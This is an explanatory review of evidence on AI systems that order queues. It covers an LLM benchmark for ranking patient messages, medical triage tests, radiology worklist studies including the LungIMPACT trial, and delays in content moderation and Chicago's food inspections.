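5/1 + 4/1.585 + 3/2 + 2/2.322 + 1/2.585 = 10.27

If the emergency goes last and the others stay in order, the total is:

4/1 + 3/1.585 + 2/2 + 1/2.322 + 5/2.585 = 9.26

NDCG is then 9.26/10.27, or 0.90, which looks like a good score even though the ranking put the emergency last. The score is high because the emergency still counts for 39% of its full value there, and every other message counts for more because it moved up.

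T-NDCG, the researchers' alternative, is a list's NDCG minus the NDCG of the same list reversed. Reversing the list above puts the emergency first and gives an NDCG of 0.92, so T-NDCG is 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02.

| Order of urgency levels, top to bottom | NDCG | NDCG of reversed list | T-NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (best) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 (top two swapped) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
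| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 (emergency last) | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (worst) | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.28 |

Swapping the top two messages lowers the score by 0.04 on either measure. Putting the emergency last lowers NDCG by 0.10 and T-NDCG by 0.30, so T-NDCG is much better at separating a small mistake from a dangerous one. A random order scores zero on average, and a perfect order usually scores less than 1, by an amount that depends on the inbox.

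For longer lists, T-NDCG at 10 counts only the first ten and last ten places. In an inbox of 30, the score is the same whether an emergency is 11th or 20th, although at six minutes a message, the patient in 20th place waits 54 minutes longer. Both measures also give far more weight to the step from first place to second than to the step from ninth to tenth. That makes sense for search results, because people stop reading partway down, but in an inbox that the doctor will finish, each step adds about the same wait.

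### Results on hospital messages

The researchers tested open models, whose weights anyone can download, both as released and after further training on labelled pairs (tuning). The table shows results for the hospital messages. The first two columns of results are based on 566 pairs, and the last is based on one inbox of 31 messages.

| Model | All pairs correct | Hard pairs correct | T-NDCG at 10 |
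|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68% | 60% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 74% | 64% | 0.77 |
| MedGemma-27B | 68% | 60% | 0.70 |
| MedGemma-27B, tuned | 77% | 72% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 58% | 0.42 |

The best model at choosing the more urgent of two messages was a tuned version of MedGemma, a medical model from Google with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It was right in 77% of all pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right in 92% of easy pairs and 72% of hard ones.

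The best sorter was a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. Tuning raised its score from 0.52 to 0.77. Gatto and colleagues don't give their relevance values. With the values in the example above, and 0 for level 6, a perfect order of this inbox would score about 0.90, so 0.77 is fairly close to the maximum.

That result comes from a single inbox with five emergencies, so a few messages being ranked well could account for much of the gain. Tuning the same model added only 0.10 on both the Reddit inbox and the inbox of written messages. The sorting scores are also unstable, since the untuned Qwen3-32B chose correctly in more pairs than the untuned 8-billion-parameter model but sorted the inbox worse.

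Gatto and colleagues conclude that models rank messages better by comparing pairs than by assigning each message an urgency level, but their results are mixed. On hospital messages, tuned MedGemma scored 0.75 with pairs and 0.66 with levels. On Reddit messages, it did about equally well with both methods. The untuned Qwen3-32B sorted the hospital inbox much better with levels (0.62) than with pairs (0.42). Comparing pairs does avoid large groups of ties. With only six levels, many messages share a level, and shuffling the tied messages typically changed the score by 0.05 to 0.09.

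The models also made little use of patients' medical records. Removing the records from the written messages barely changed accuracy for two of the three tuned models tested, but lowered MedGemma's from 73% to 70%. The models may therefore rank a patient too low when the patient's history makes a mild symptom dangerous.

### Why the reasoning models did badly

Qwen3-32B can write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. It was right on 70% of hospital pairs with this reasoning turned off and 53% with it on. With reasoning on, its accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

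The scoring method probably explains much of this. A reasoning model answers only yes or no, and the researchers treat "yes" as a probability of 1. If it gives the same answer with the two messages in either order, neither message ranks higher, and the test apparently counts the pair as wrong. The other models can settle a near-tie with a small difference in probability. Gatto and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and suspect that reasoning exaggerates the effect of input order. The prompts in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which compare pairs of emergency patients, let the model answer "Tie". A test that allowed this answer could count ties separately from mistakes.

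GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, did better. Its 120-billion-parameter version was right in 77% of Reddit pairs, as good as any untuned model. Only the 20-billion-parameter version ran on the hospital's secure machine, where it was right in 63% of pairs. That machine had no internet access, so the researchers couldn't test the leading commercial models on the hospital messages. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence that reasoning makes models worse at ranking urgency, and its best scores probably understate what the strongest models could do.

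### Age and gender

An appendix checks two models for differences by age and gender on the 435 pairs of written messages in the test inbox. GPT-OSS ranked 64% of pairs correctly when the less urgent patient was a woman and 32% when the less urgent patient was a man. For tuned MedGemma, the figures were 75% and 60%. Both models were slightly more accurate when the more urgent patient was a man. These results suggest that the models ranked men too high.

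The evidence is weaker than 435 independent pairs would provide, because the pairs reuse the same 30 patients. Each patient appears in 29 pairs and men fill 145 places, so only five of the patients were men. One or two unusual messages could have produced the whole gap. The appendix reports no significant link between errors and which patient was older. Testing the same message with only the patient's gender changed would give a much clearer answer.

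### Newer tests of medical triage

Several tests from 2026 used newer or larger models, though they asked for urgency levels instead of a ranking. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used the most recent models. The study tested six models in August, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 invented cases and asked each question three times. The models chose the right level in 89% of responses. They sent 93% to 100% of emergencies to the emergency department, but correctly identified only 52% to 88% of the patients who could safely stay at home. Half of the cases were emergencies, a far higher share than in most inboxes.

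Models did worse on real patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' ratings with doctors' five-level ratings of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements most and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best model, from DeepSeek, scored 0.467, and the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning scored 0.176. On average, every model rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did, which in a queue puts more people ahead of the true emergencies.

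*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for consumers, underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. All 64 came from variations on four cases, and 28 of the 33 errors involved a worsening asthma attack. The tool made no such errors on textbook emergencies such as stroke.

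*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the original versions of those four cases. With the original prompt, which required a one-letter answer, the models rated 17% of emergencies too low. The figure was 50% when the cases were in a patient's own words and the models could answer freely, and 21% with the same wording but a one-letter answer. All the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as less than emergency care. So the way a test converts advice into an urgency level can change the apparent error rate more than the choice of model.

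In these tests, the newest models rarely miss obvious emergencies when the description is complete. The results are less reassuring about whether models can tell moderately urgent cases from routine ones, which is most of what a prioritizer has to do. The tests also can't show whether newer models would score above 77% on PMR-Bench's hospital messages.

### Support tickets and security alerts

Wording also affects how accurately models prioritize support tickets. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a written rule for assigning tickets one of five priority levels, based on the urgency of the request, the customer's anger and the customer's service tier. The best specialized decision model tested was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its accuracy varied by 24 percentage points when the researchers reworded the rule without changing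 its meaning. Two Outlook users who give Copilot the same instruction in different words might also get different priorities.

Jev's probabilities were also overconfident. When the researchers removed the customer's tier, two priority levels fitted equally well, but Jev still gave one of them an average probability of 89%. A system that used those probabilities to sort tickets would treat a guess as a confident judgment.

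Security teams do a related task when they sort through thousands of automated alerts, most of them harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on 1,247 alerts. The model investigated each alert and either closed it or passed it to an analyst. Under each of five common ways of organizing the work, it wrongly closed at least 40% of the 225 alerts that came from attacks. It often searched the logs, found nothing, and treated the empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless.

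The researchers then split the work among several AI agents. One proposed a decision, another challenged it, and a third made the final judgment and needed stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. This cut missed attacks to 3.1%, but 18.4% of alerts reached analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% with the other methods. The researchers didn't use a newer model to get this improvement, so a poor benchmark score may reflect how people set up the model as much as what it can do. But nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, and the new system missed all three alerts from a rarer kind. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that in a smaller test of 135 alerts, GPT-5 recognized false alarms almost perfectly.

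### How a test inbox differs from a live one

PMR-Bench's pairs are clearer than those a doctor would face. For the Reddit and hospital pairs, a language model checked the clinicians' replies twice, with different prompts, and the researchers kept a pair only if both checks agreed that one patient was clearly more urgent. They also removed replies that didn't fit any level and limited the messages in these pairs to adults with new symptoms. Models are most likely to misrank ambiguous messages, so their accuracy in a live inbox could well be lower. The benchmark also doesn't test text planted to mislead the model.

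The labels depend on what clinicians did, which isn't always what the patient needed. A doctor who offers an appointment tomorrow may think the case is urgent or may just have a free slot. If a doctor mistook an emergency for a minor complaint, a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* found that staff had given too low a priority to a third of 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions, including subarachnoid bleeds.

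Using a language model to produce the labels adds another source of error. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 300 health questions by urgency, then checked the labels and changed 38% of them. The models that labelled PMR-Bench had an easier task because they were given the clinician's reply.

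The test inbox also gets no new messages, so the benchmark can't detect starvation. Gatto and colleagues recognize this risk and suggest adding time in the inbox to the score. The benchmark doesn't include how long each message takes to answer or how busy the doctor is, so the same T-NDCG could mean a delay of a few minutes at one clinic and a day at another.

The length of a delay doesn't show what harm it did to patients. In the emergency department study, patients with subarachnoid bleeds whom staff had ranked too low waited only 2.4 minutes longer for a brain scan order, after adjustment for other differences. Among patients who received drugs to lower their blood pressure, those ranked too low waited 33 minutes longer for the drugs. PMR-Bench doesn't measure harm either, because it has no data on what happened to patients after the reply.

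## Hospital studies of AI-ordered reading lists

Radiology departments record when each scan arrives and when someone reports on it, so researchers can measure real waits with and without a prioritizer. Radiologists normally read every scan eventually, so the prioritizer mainly affects when each one is read. This makes these studies the most direct field evidence on systems that mainly control timing.

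### How triage devices work and what US regulators require

LungIMPACT, the English trial in which Woznitza and colleagues switched prioritization on and off by day, used a typical setup. The hospital sends each chest X-ray, with the patient's identity masked, to a cloud service. Software called qXR checks it for 29 kinds of abnormality and returns a marked-up copy to the hospital's image archive. On days with prioritization, the software also sends an alert to the reading list for every X-ray it classes as abnormal, so staff can report on it first.

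Some products move flagged scans up the list, while others only alert the radiologist. *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* compared these approaches for bleeding in the brain. A pop-up window or a mark beside the scan had no effect on waits. When staff used the flags to reorder the list, the average wait was 12.0 minutes for flagged scans and 15.5 minutes for unflagged ones, after adjustment for the state of the queue.

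The US rules for these devices are in the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). The agency created the category in 2018 for Viz.ai's ContaCT. A device in this category alerts chosen clinicians to a time-sensitive scan. It doesn't mark a location on the original image or remove any scan from the queue, and the hospital's usual process remains the default for every patient. Makers of later products can apply through the 510(k) process by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

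Makers must describe their algorithm, test it on enough cases from important groups of patients, and show that it provides "effective triage". The FDA's example is a shorter time to review for prioritized images. Labels must describe situations in which the device may fail.

The FDA also lists the risk that alerts "may result in deprioritization of review of images from other patients". It addresses this risk with the same testing and labeling requirements. The rule doesn't explicitly require makers to measure how much longer other patients wait, so a maker can meet the FDA's example of effective triage using only data on flagged scans.

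### AI-ordered chest X-rays in Singapore

Some of the largest time savings come from a hospital in Singapore. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists report on 1,054 chest X-rays twice. The radiologists first worked through the X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. At least four weeks later, they reported on them again in an order set by AI, which sorted the X-rays into four categories: critical (collapsed lungs and air in the abdomen), urgent (findings such as fluid around the lungs), nonurgent (findings such as scarring) and normal.

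The second session also introduced a mandatory tool that drafted reports. It listed the AI's findings, and the radiologist accepted or rejected each one and could edit the text.

The table shows median times in minutes. Turnaround runs from the start of the radiologist's session to the finished report, so it leaves out any wait before the session. Report writing runs from opening the X-ray to finishing the report.

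| AI category | X-rays | Turnaround, FIFO | Turnaround, with AI | Report writing, FIFO | Report writing, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 563 | 19 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Urgent | 442 | 700 | 53 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Nonurgent | 169 | 684 | 65 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Normal | 415 | 672 | 64 | 2 | 0.2 |

Across all X-rays, the median wait before a radiologist opened the image fell from 687 minutes to 42, and median report-writing time fell from 2 minutes to about half a minute.

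Reordering can't explain why turnaround fell by at least 90% in every category, because moving some X-rays up a list moves others down. The AI's order should have lengthened the average wait slightly, since it put normal X-rays last and those were the quickest to report on.

Faster report writing explains only a small part of the 794-minute drop in average turnaround. Each radiologist had about 132 X-rays, so if every report took a minute and a half less, the last one would be ready about 200 minutes sooner and the average one about 100 minutes sooner.

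Most of the rest probably comes from other differences between the sessions. In the first, radiologists worked through the department's live list, and the recorded times may have included breaks and other duties. In the second, they worked through a saved set of X-rays in a different system. Sridharan and colleagues suggest that assigning X-rays directly to radiologists cut administrative delays, but acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the changes.

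Comparing categories within the AI session gives a better idea of what reordering did. The average turnaround in that session was 82 minutes, and each category would have averaged roughly that with the same drafting tool and a first-in, first-out list. Critical X-rays instead averaged 42 minutes, urgent ones 79, nonurgent ones 83 and normal ones 88. So reordering seems to have shortened turnaround by about 40 minutes for critical X-rays and 3 for urgent ones, and lengthened it by about 6 for normal ones. The figure for critical X-rays is uncertain because there were only 28 of them. The gap between urgent and normal X-rays is smaller than a strict urgent-first order would normally produce, so radiologists may not have followed the AI's order closely.

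The results don't show how long missed urgent X-rays waited. If the AI called a collapsed lung normal, that X-ray would count as normal. In 33 cases, radiologists added findings that the AI hadn't flagged, but the study doesn't give their waiting times. It also couldn't show whether patients did better, because radiologists had reported on every X-ray before the AI session began.

### Blood clots and brain bleeds

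In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025), Thompson, Fergus and colleagues from the FDA and the University of Chicago studied a triage AI for blood clots in the lungs, with no AI drafting tool in use that could also have affected the results. They compared 623 scans showing clots from before a hospital installed the AI with 1,060 from afterwards. Average report turnaround fell from 69 minutes to 47 during weekday working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 45 minutes to 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

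Queueing theory predicts this pattern. Scans of all kinds arrived every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, and moving a scan to the front of a short list saves little time. The FDA's single-disease simulator, QuCAD, predicted savings of 30 minutes in working hours and 2 minutes otherwise, close to the observed 22 and 3. This is encouraging, but the true saving in working hours could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 39 minutes, and the researchers had to estimate how many radiologists were on duty.

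Thompson and colleagues discarded 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the records showed the report as finished before the scan. Staff had entered the scan times by hand. The period with AI ran from about December 2019 to April 2022, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when staffing and the mix of patients may have changed.

Another before-and-after study, by Batra and colleagues, found that the average wait for scans showing clots fell from 33.4 minutes to 21.4, while reading time barely changed. According to Medical Xpress (2023), during regular hours the wait fell only for scans that doctors had ordered as routine, not for those already marked urgent. This suggests that the AI helps most when people have not already prioritized a scan.

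Other hospitals gained little or nothing. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) covered 9,954 head scans at one center. Reports on scans showing bleeding took an average of 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 with it. Radiologists detected about as many bleeds either way, but with AI their false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.7% of scans without a bleed.

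The AI in that study alerted radiologists through a floating pop-up, the kind of alert that had no effect on waits in the comparison of alert types. The result is therefore better evidence against pop-ups than against reordering. A study of lung clots led by Steven Rothenberg of the University of Alabama at Birmingham found shorter waits but no clear improvement in turnaround. According to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*, the team recommended that future studies build the AI into the reading list. Kim, Jang and Oh report that after their hospital introduced software for brain bleeds, its radiologists substantially changed their daily reading order and read scans with bleeds sooner.

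The choice of measure also affects the result. AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* describes a hospital where, after AI was introduced, report turnaround rose from 60 to 63 minutes but the time to communicate a bleed fell from 70 to 63 minutes. A phone call to the emergency doctor may matter more to the patient than the finished report, and most of these studies don't record it.

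### The LungIMPACT trial

LungIMPACT is much stronger evidence than the before-and-after studies because it randomized which days used AI prioritization. Woznitza and colleagues analyzed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. Reports came sooner on days with prioritization, but patients didn't get a diagnosis or treatment significantly sooner.

| Median time from X-ray | Prioritization off | Prioritization on |
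|---|---|---|
| To report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancers were at similar stages at diagnosis in the two groups. The median time to a CT scan was longer than the median time to a diagnosis because many of the scans were unrelated to the original X-ray. Among scans done within 14 days, which were more likely to be related, the median time to a scan was 8 days in both groups.

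The likely reason is that patients spent most of their time waiting for a CT appointment. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days. If the next free appointment is in two weeks, getting the X-ray report 13 hours sooner does little good. Only 88 patients had a same-day CT scan on days with prioritization, compared with 84 on other days.

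In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported on X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results straight for a CT scan. This cut the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancer cases, but its result suggests that faster reporting helps when the next step can also happen sooner.

The content of the radiologist's report seems to have mattered more than its timing. In LungIMPACT, the median time to a cancer diagnosis was 38 days when both the AI and the radiologist classified the X-ray as abnormal. In the 53 cases where only the AI classified it as abnormal, diagnosis took a median of 106 days. In the 22 cases where only the radiologist did, diagnosis took 50 days. Some of the difference is probably because cancers that are hard to see also take longer to confirm.

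In 2024, AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported interim findings of faster CT scans, but the final analysis did not confirm them. Woznitza and colleagues now recommend against using AI to prioritize X-rays in this setting. That seems right for patients who face weeks of further waiting, but the finding is weak evidence about brain bleeds, where doctors can act within minutes of a report. A second trial of prioritization, in Glasgow, was still under way when the LungIMPACT results came out in March 2026.

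### The case for faster treatment

Software makers and many clinicians argue that some conditions are too dangerous for scans to be read in order of arrival. In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, Cotena, Ayobi and colleagues (2024) argue this for aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, citing a risk of death that rises by 1% to 2% an hour during the first day. Several of the researchers work for Avicenna.AI, which makes the software they tested.

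Three radiologists each read the same 95 scans with and without the AI, in a simulation where every scan arrived at once. The average time to assess a dissection the AI detected fell from 15.8 minutes to 5.1. If treatment started 11 minutes sooner and the risk of death rose at a constant rate until treatment, that would prevent roughly 2 to 4 deaths per 1,000 patients with dissections.

But only about half of those 11 minutes came from the AI's ordering of the list. The AI also showed readers where the tear was, and their average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 14. More than a third of the scans showed dissections, far more than on an ordinary list. The main result also left out the two dissections that the AI missed, which are the most likely to wait longer because of the AI.

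Some evidence suggests that patients with brain bleeds did better after hospitals adopted AI to detect them. Ridley (2021), in *AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage saves lives*, reports that Sheba Medical Center in Israel had lower rates of death, readmission and disability in the year after adoption than in the year before. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a single-hospital study in which the average stay for these patients fell from 10.9 days to 9.6. Neither comparison was randomized, so changes in staffing, treatment or the mix of patients could explain the improvements. The alerts may also have helped radiologists notice bleeds they would otherwise have missed, which would benefit patients regardless of the reading order.

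### Waits at the back of the list

Critics object that studies of faster treatment rarely measure what happens to the other patients. The table shows what five of the studies measured besides the time saved on flagged scans.

| Study | Waits for unflagged scans | Waits for urgent scans the AI missed | Waits for urgent conditions the AI doesn't look for | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sridharan and colleagues | Turnaround by AI category | No | No | No |
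| Thompson and colleagues | No | Only within the average for all clots | No | No |
| Savage and colleagues | No | Only within the average for all bleeds | No | No |
| Cotena and colleagues | Only within the average for all scans | No | No | No |
| Woznitza and colleagues | Only within the average for all X-rays | Time to CT and diagnosis, with "on" and "off" days combined | No | Cancer stage and time to treatment, with no clear difference |

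Two other studies report waits for unflagged scans. An abstract from the American Roentgen Ray Society's 2023 meeting reports that routine lung scans waited an average of 59 minutes before the hospital introduced AI. Afterwards, flagged scans waited 13 minutes and routine scans that the AI didn't move up waited 68. The nine-minute increase could be due to chance, since the plausible range for the 68-minute average is 47 to 97 minutes.

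*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* covers 8,723 head scans. Among outpatients, scans the AI flagged for bleeding waited an average of 70 minutes, and the rest waited 674. In the emergency department, the averages were 72 and 85 minutes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study has no data from before the AI was introduced, so it is unclear whether unflagged outpatient scans waited longer because of the AI or would have waited eleven hours anyway. The AI caught 88% of bleeds, but the average waits for unflagged scans combine the bleeds it missed with scans that showed no bleeding.

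Some kinds of bleed are also easier to miss than others. At the hospital where bleeds were communicated sooner, the AI caught only 80% of subarachnoid bleeds and 69% of subdural ones, according to AuntMinnie. A single detection rate for all bleeds would hide which patients were most likely to end up at the back of the reading list.

The harm from delay may still be small when an AI flags very few scans. At the hospital Thompson and colleagues studied, lung scans for suspected clots made up about 3% of the radiologists' list, and at its advertised accuracy the AI would flag less than 1% of the whole list. Even if flagged scans took three times as long to read as the average one, they would make up only about 2% of the work. By the queueing formula, other patients would then wait about 2% longer, or a little over a minute on a one-hour wait.

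The slowest reports at that hospital are also reassuring about the roughly 9% of clots that the AI misses. If it had pushed many of those scans far down the list, the longest waits should have grown. During working hours, the slowest 2.5% of scans showing clots took more than 425 minutes to report before the AI and more than 199 afterwards. Outside working hours, that threshold rose slightly, from 175 minutes to 186.

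That reassurance doesn't extend to hospitals that flag much more of the list. The Singapore AI put 45% of X-rays in its top two categories, and Sridharan and colleagues warn that departments with fewer radiologists might leave normal and nonurgent X-rays waiting longer. A hospital can also end up flagging a large share of its list by running several single-disease tools at once. In the FDA's simulations of two such tools, patients with a third condition faced significant delays. None of these hospital studies measured how long such patients waited.

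## Records from content moderation and public services

Social media platforms and public agencies also record how long items wait, and some publish the records. These records cover far more items than any hospital study. But they rarely give an item's rank or the time it joined a queue, so it is hard to tell which delays a prioritizer could have prevented.

### How long illegal posts stay online

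The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Each record gives the date of the post and the date the platform acted on it. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used about 513,000 records from 2024 to estimate how long illegal posts stay up on five platforms. They then simulated how much removing posts at that speed limits their spread.

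They kept only records in which the platform gave illegality as its reason for acting. These records cover a small and unusual part of moderation, because platforms classify more than 99% of what they act on as breaking their own rules.

The researchers summarized the delays with an exponential survival curve, which assumes that a post is equally likely to come down on any day, however long it has been up. The share still online after t days is:

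P(t) = e^(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the average time a post stays online. If τ is 31 days, 97% of posts are still online after a day, 80% after a week and 37% after 31 days. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each platform.

| Platform | Records | Estimated average time online (days) | Share still online after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 | 31% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 | 80% |
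| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 | 92% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 | 95% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 | 98% |

The curve fits short delays fairly well, but the real records contain more very long delays than it predicts. Truong and colleagues therefore call their estimates optimistic.

The averages also combine very different kinds of content. Copyright violations make up 92% of YouTube's records, with an estimated average of 276 days. A copyright owner may not notice a video for months, so YouTube's overall average shows little about how quickly it handles other content, such as hate speech, which averaged 12 days. TikTok's averages ranged from one day for child endangerment to 54 days for fraud.

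### How the benefit of removal shrinks

The simulated network has 10,006 accounts joined by about 1.8 million follower links, which the researchers took from Twitter data. At each step, an account can post something new, reshare a message from its feed or do nothing. Accounts are more likely to reshare messages that are appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of new posts are illegal. At every step, each illegal post has the same chance of removal, which deletes it from all feeds. The researchers varied that chance so that illegal posts stayed online for between two hours and 739 days on average. They compared 70 runs at each setting with 70 runs without removal.

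When illegal posts stayed up for less than nine hours on average, removal cut their share of users' feeds by at least 95%. It cut views and the number of people who saw any illegal post by a similar amount. When posts stayed up for an average of one day, views and people reached fell by only about 60%. The effect on feeds had almost disappeared at 46 days, and the effects on views and reach faded faster. By this estimate, TikTok's and Facebook's removals do some good, but the other three platforms remove posts too late to make a significant difference to what is in people's feeds.

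Accounts mostly reshare recent posts, so much of a post's audience sees it early, and removing it later is less valuable. This favors reviewing new posts before month-old ones.

That conclusion depends on counting every view equally. An intimate image posted without the subject's consent may keep hurting that person for as long as it is online, even if few people see it each day. The simulation also assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. If they are more appealing, it underestimates the harm from delay.

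### How much of the delay is a queue

Truong and colleagues measured the time from posting to removal, which includes the time before anyone noticed the post, the time a report waited for a moderator, and the review itself. A system that prioritizes reports can shorten only the wait for a moderator.

The wait between a report and a moderator's decision may be a small part of a post's total time online. Truong and colleagues point out that most platforms reported a median response within 24 hours of a notification in 2024, and infer that a large part of the long delays comes before anyone detects or flags the post. If someone reports a post after 30 days and it then waits a day for a moderator, even a perfect prioritizer could cut its time online by only about 3%. But if someone reports a post within minutes, it spends nearly all of its time online in the queue. In the simulation, the difference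 between a few hours and a full day is large, so ordering matters most for posts that people report early.

The database has other problems. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, checked all 353 million records that eight platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. X reported that it had acted on the day of posting in every case and had never used automation, which is hardly believable. The field for the date of the content can instead hold the date someone registered an account. If a platform suspends a five-year-old account over yesterday's post, the record may show a five-year delay.

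Comparing moderation delays by posting date can make it look as if platforms have become faster when they haven't, because recent posts haven't existed long enough to have long delays. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) found an average delay of 457.9 days for content posted before the database opened in September 2023, and 3.9 days for content posted afterwards. They suggest that platforms may have become faster as their practices matured or as they prepared for the new law. But their sample covers ten days in November 2023, so anything posted after the opening was at most about nine weeks old, and a video that would take a year to come down couldn't appear in the second group. The gap would have been large even if no platform had changed its speed.

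### Bluesky's public log

Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, publishes a log of its moderation labels, so outsiders can study them without relying on a company summary. A label such as "rude" or "threat" hides a post or puts a warning on it, depending on the label and the user's settings. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 10.6 million labels on posts from 2025 and measured the time from each post to its label.

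| Label | Median delay | Slowest 5% took more than |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1.7 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 10.3 days |
| Takedown (removal) | 8.5 hours | 13.8 days |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 52.3 days |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 58.7 days |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 80.4 days |

The researchers took delays of seconds as a sign of automation and delays of hours or days as a sign that people were involved. Bluesky's transparency report supports this, since it lists "rude", "threat" and "intolerant" as labels that people apply.

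Half of the self-harm labels appeared within about ten seconds, but one in twenty took more than ten days. Bluesky reports that people apply about 8% of self-harm labels, so the slow ones are probably on posts that the software missed and a moderator found later.

Posts with threats typically waited more than a week for a label, although a threat can be among the most urgent things a moderator sees. This delay doesn't prove that Bluesky ranks threats low, because moderators may reach the worst cases sooner. Bluesky removed posts outright after a median of 8.5 hours, and those posts most often contained wishes for political leaders to die violently. Like the EU's database, the log doesn't record when someone first reported a post.

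Many harmful posts never get a label. Three of the researchers judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful, of which Bluesky had labeled six, or 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true share could be from about 9% to 42%. Software had applied all six labels. Of the 17 posts that needed a label people normally apply, Bluesky had labeled none. Reordering the moderators' queue would not help posts that never enter it, and the researchers note that moderators usually see only posts that someone reports or the system flags.

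### Chicago's restaurant inspections

Chicago built a model to change the timing of its food inspections. The city's health department makes unannounced routine inspections of more than 15,000 restaurants, shops and other food businesses. In 2015, it began using the model to estimate the chance that an inspector will find a critical violation, such as food at an unsafe temperature. The department's director of food protection uses these estimates and other knowledge to schedule inspections.

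In the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, the city's data scientists took 1,637 inspections that had already happened in September and October 2014 and gave the earliest dates to the businesses the model scored highest. This order would have found 69% of violators in the first half of the work, compared with 55% in normal operations, and reached them about a week earlier on average. Although the page uses the term "two month pilot", inspectors didn't follow the new order.

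*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) was the first independent check of the model. Violators would have been inspected 7.4 days earlier on average, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 25.2 days. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly four in ten violators would have been inspected later than they were. Kannan and colleagues confirm that some inspections moved later but don't say how many.

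They also found that the score depended more on the inspector than on the restaurant. To protect inspectors' privacy, the city had sorted them into six groups named after colors. In the training data, "purple" inspectors found critical violations in 41% of their inspections and "brown" inspectors in 2.4%. The model adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into odds. Purple has a weight of 1.555 and brown has −1.306, so the predicted odds of a violation at the same restaurant are e^(1.555 + 1.306), or about 17, times higher with a purple inspector than with a brown one. A critical violation at the previous inspection multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

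In the test, the model put all 99 restaurants linked to purple inspectors among the first 234 inspections. Inspectors found critical violations at 43 of them, so the model was good at predicting what inspectors would write down, but it may not have found the most dangerous kitchens. If brown inspectors are lenient, their restaurants may have just as many hazards but fewer on record. The model then ranks those restaurants last because nobody recorded the hazards, which is a form of the selective labels problem.

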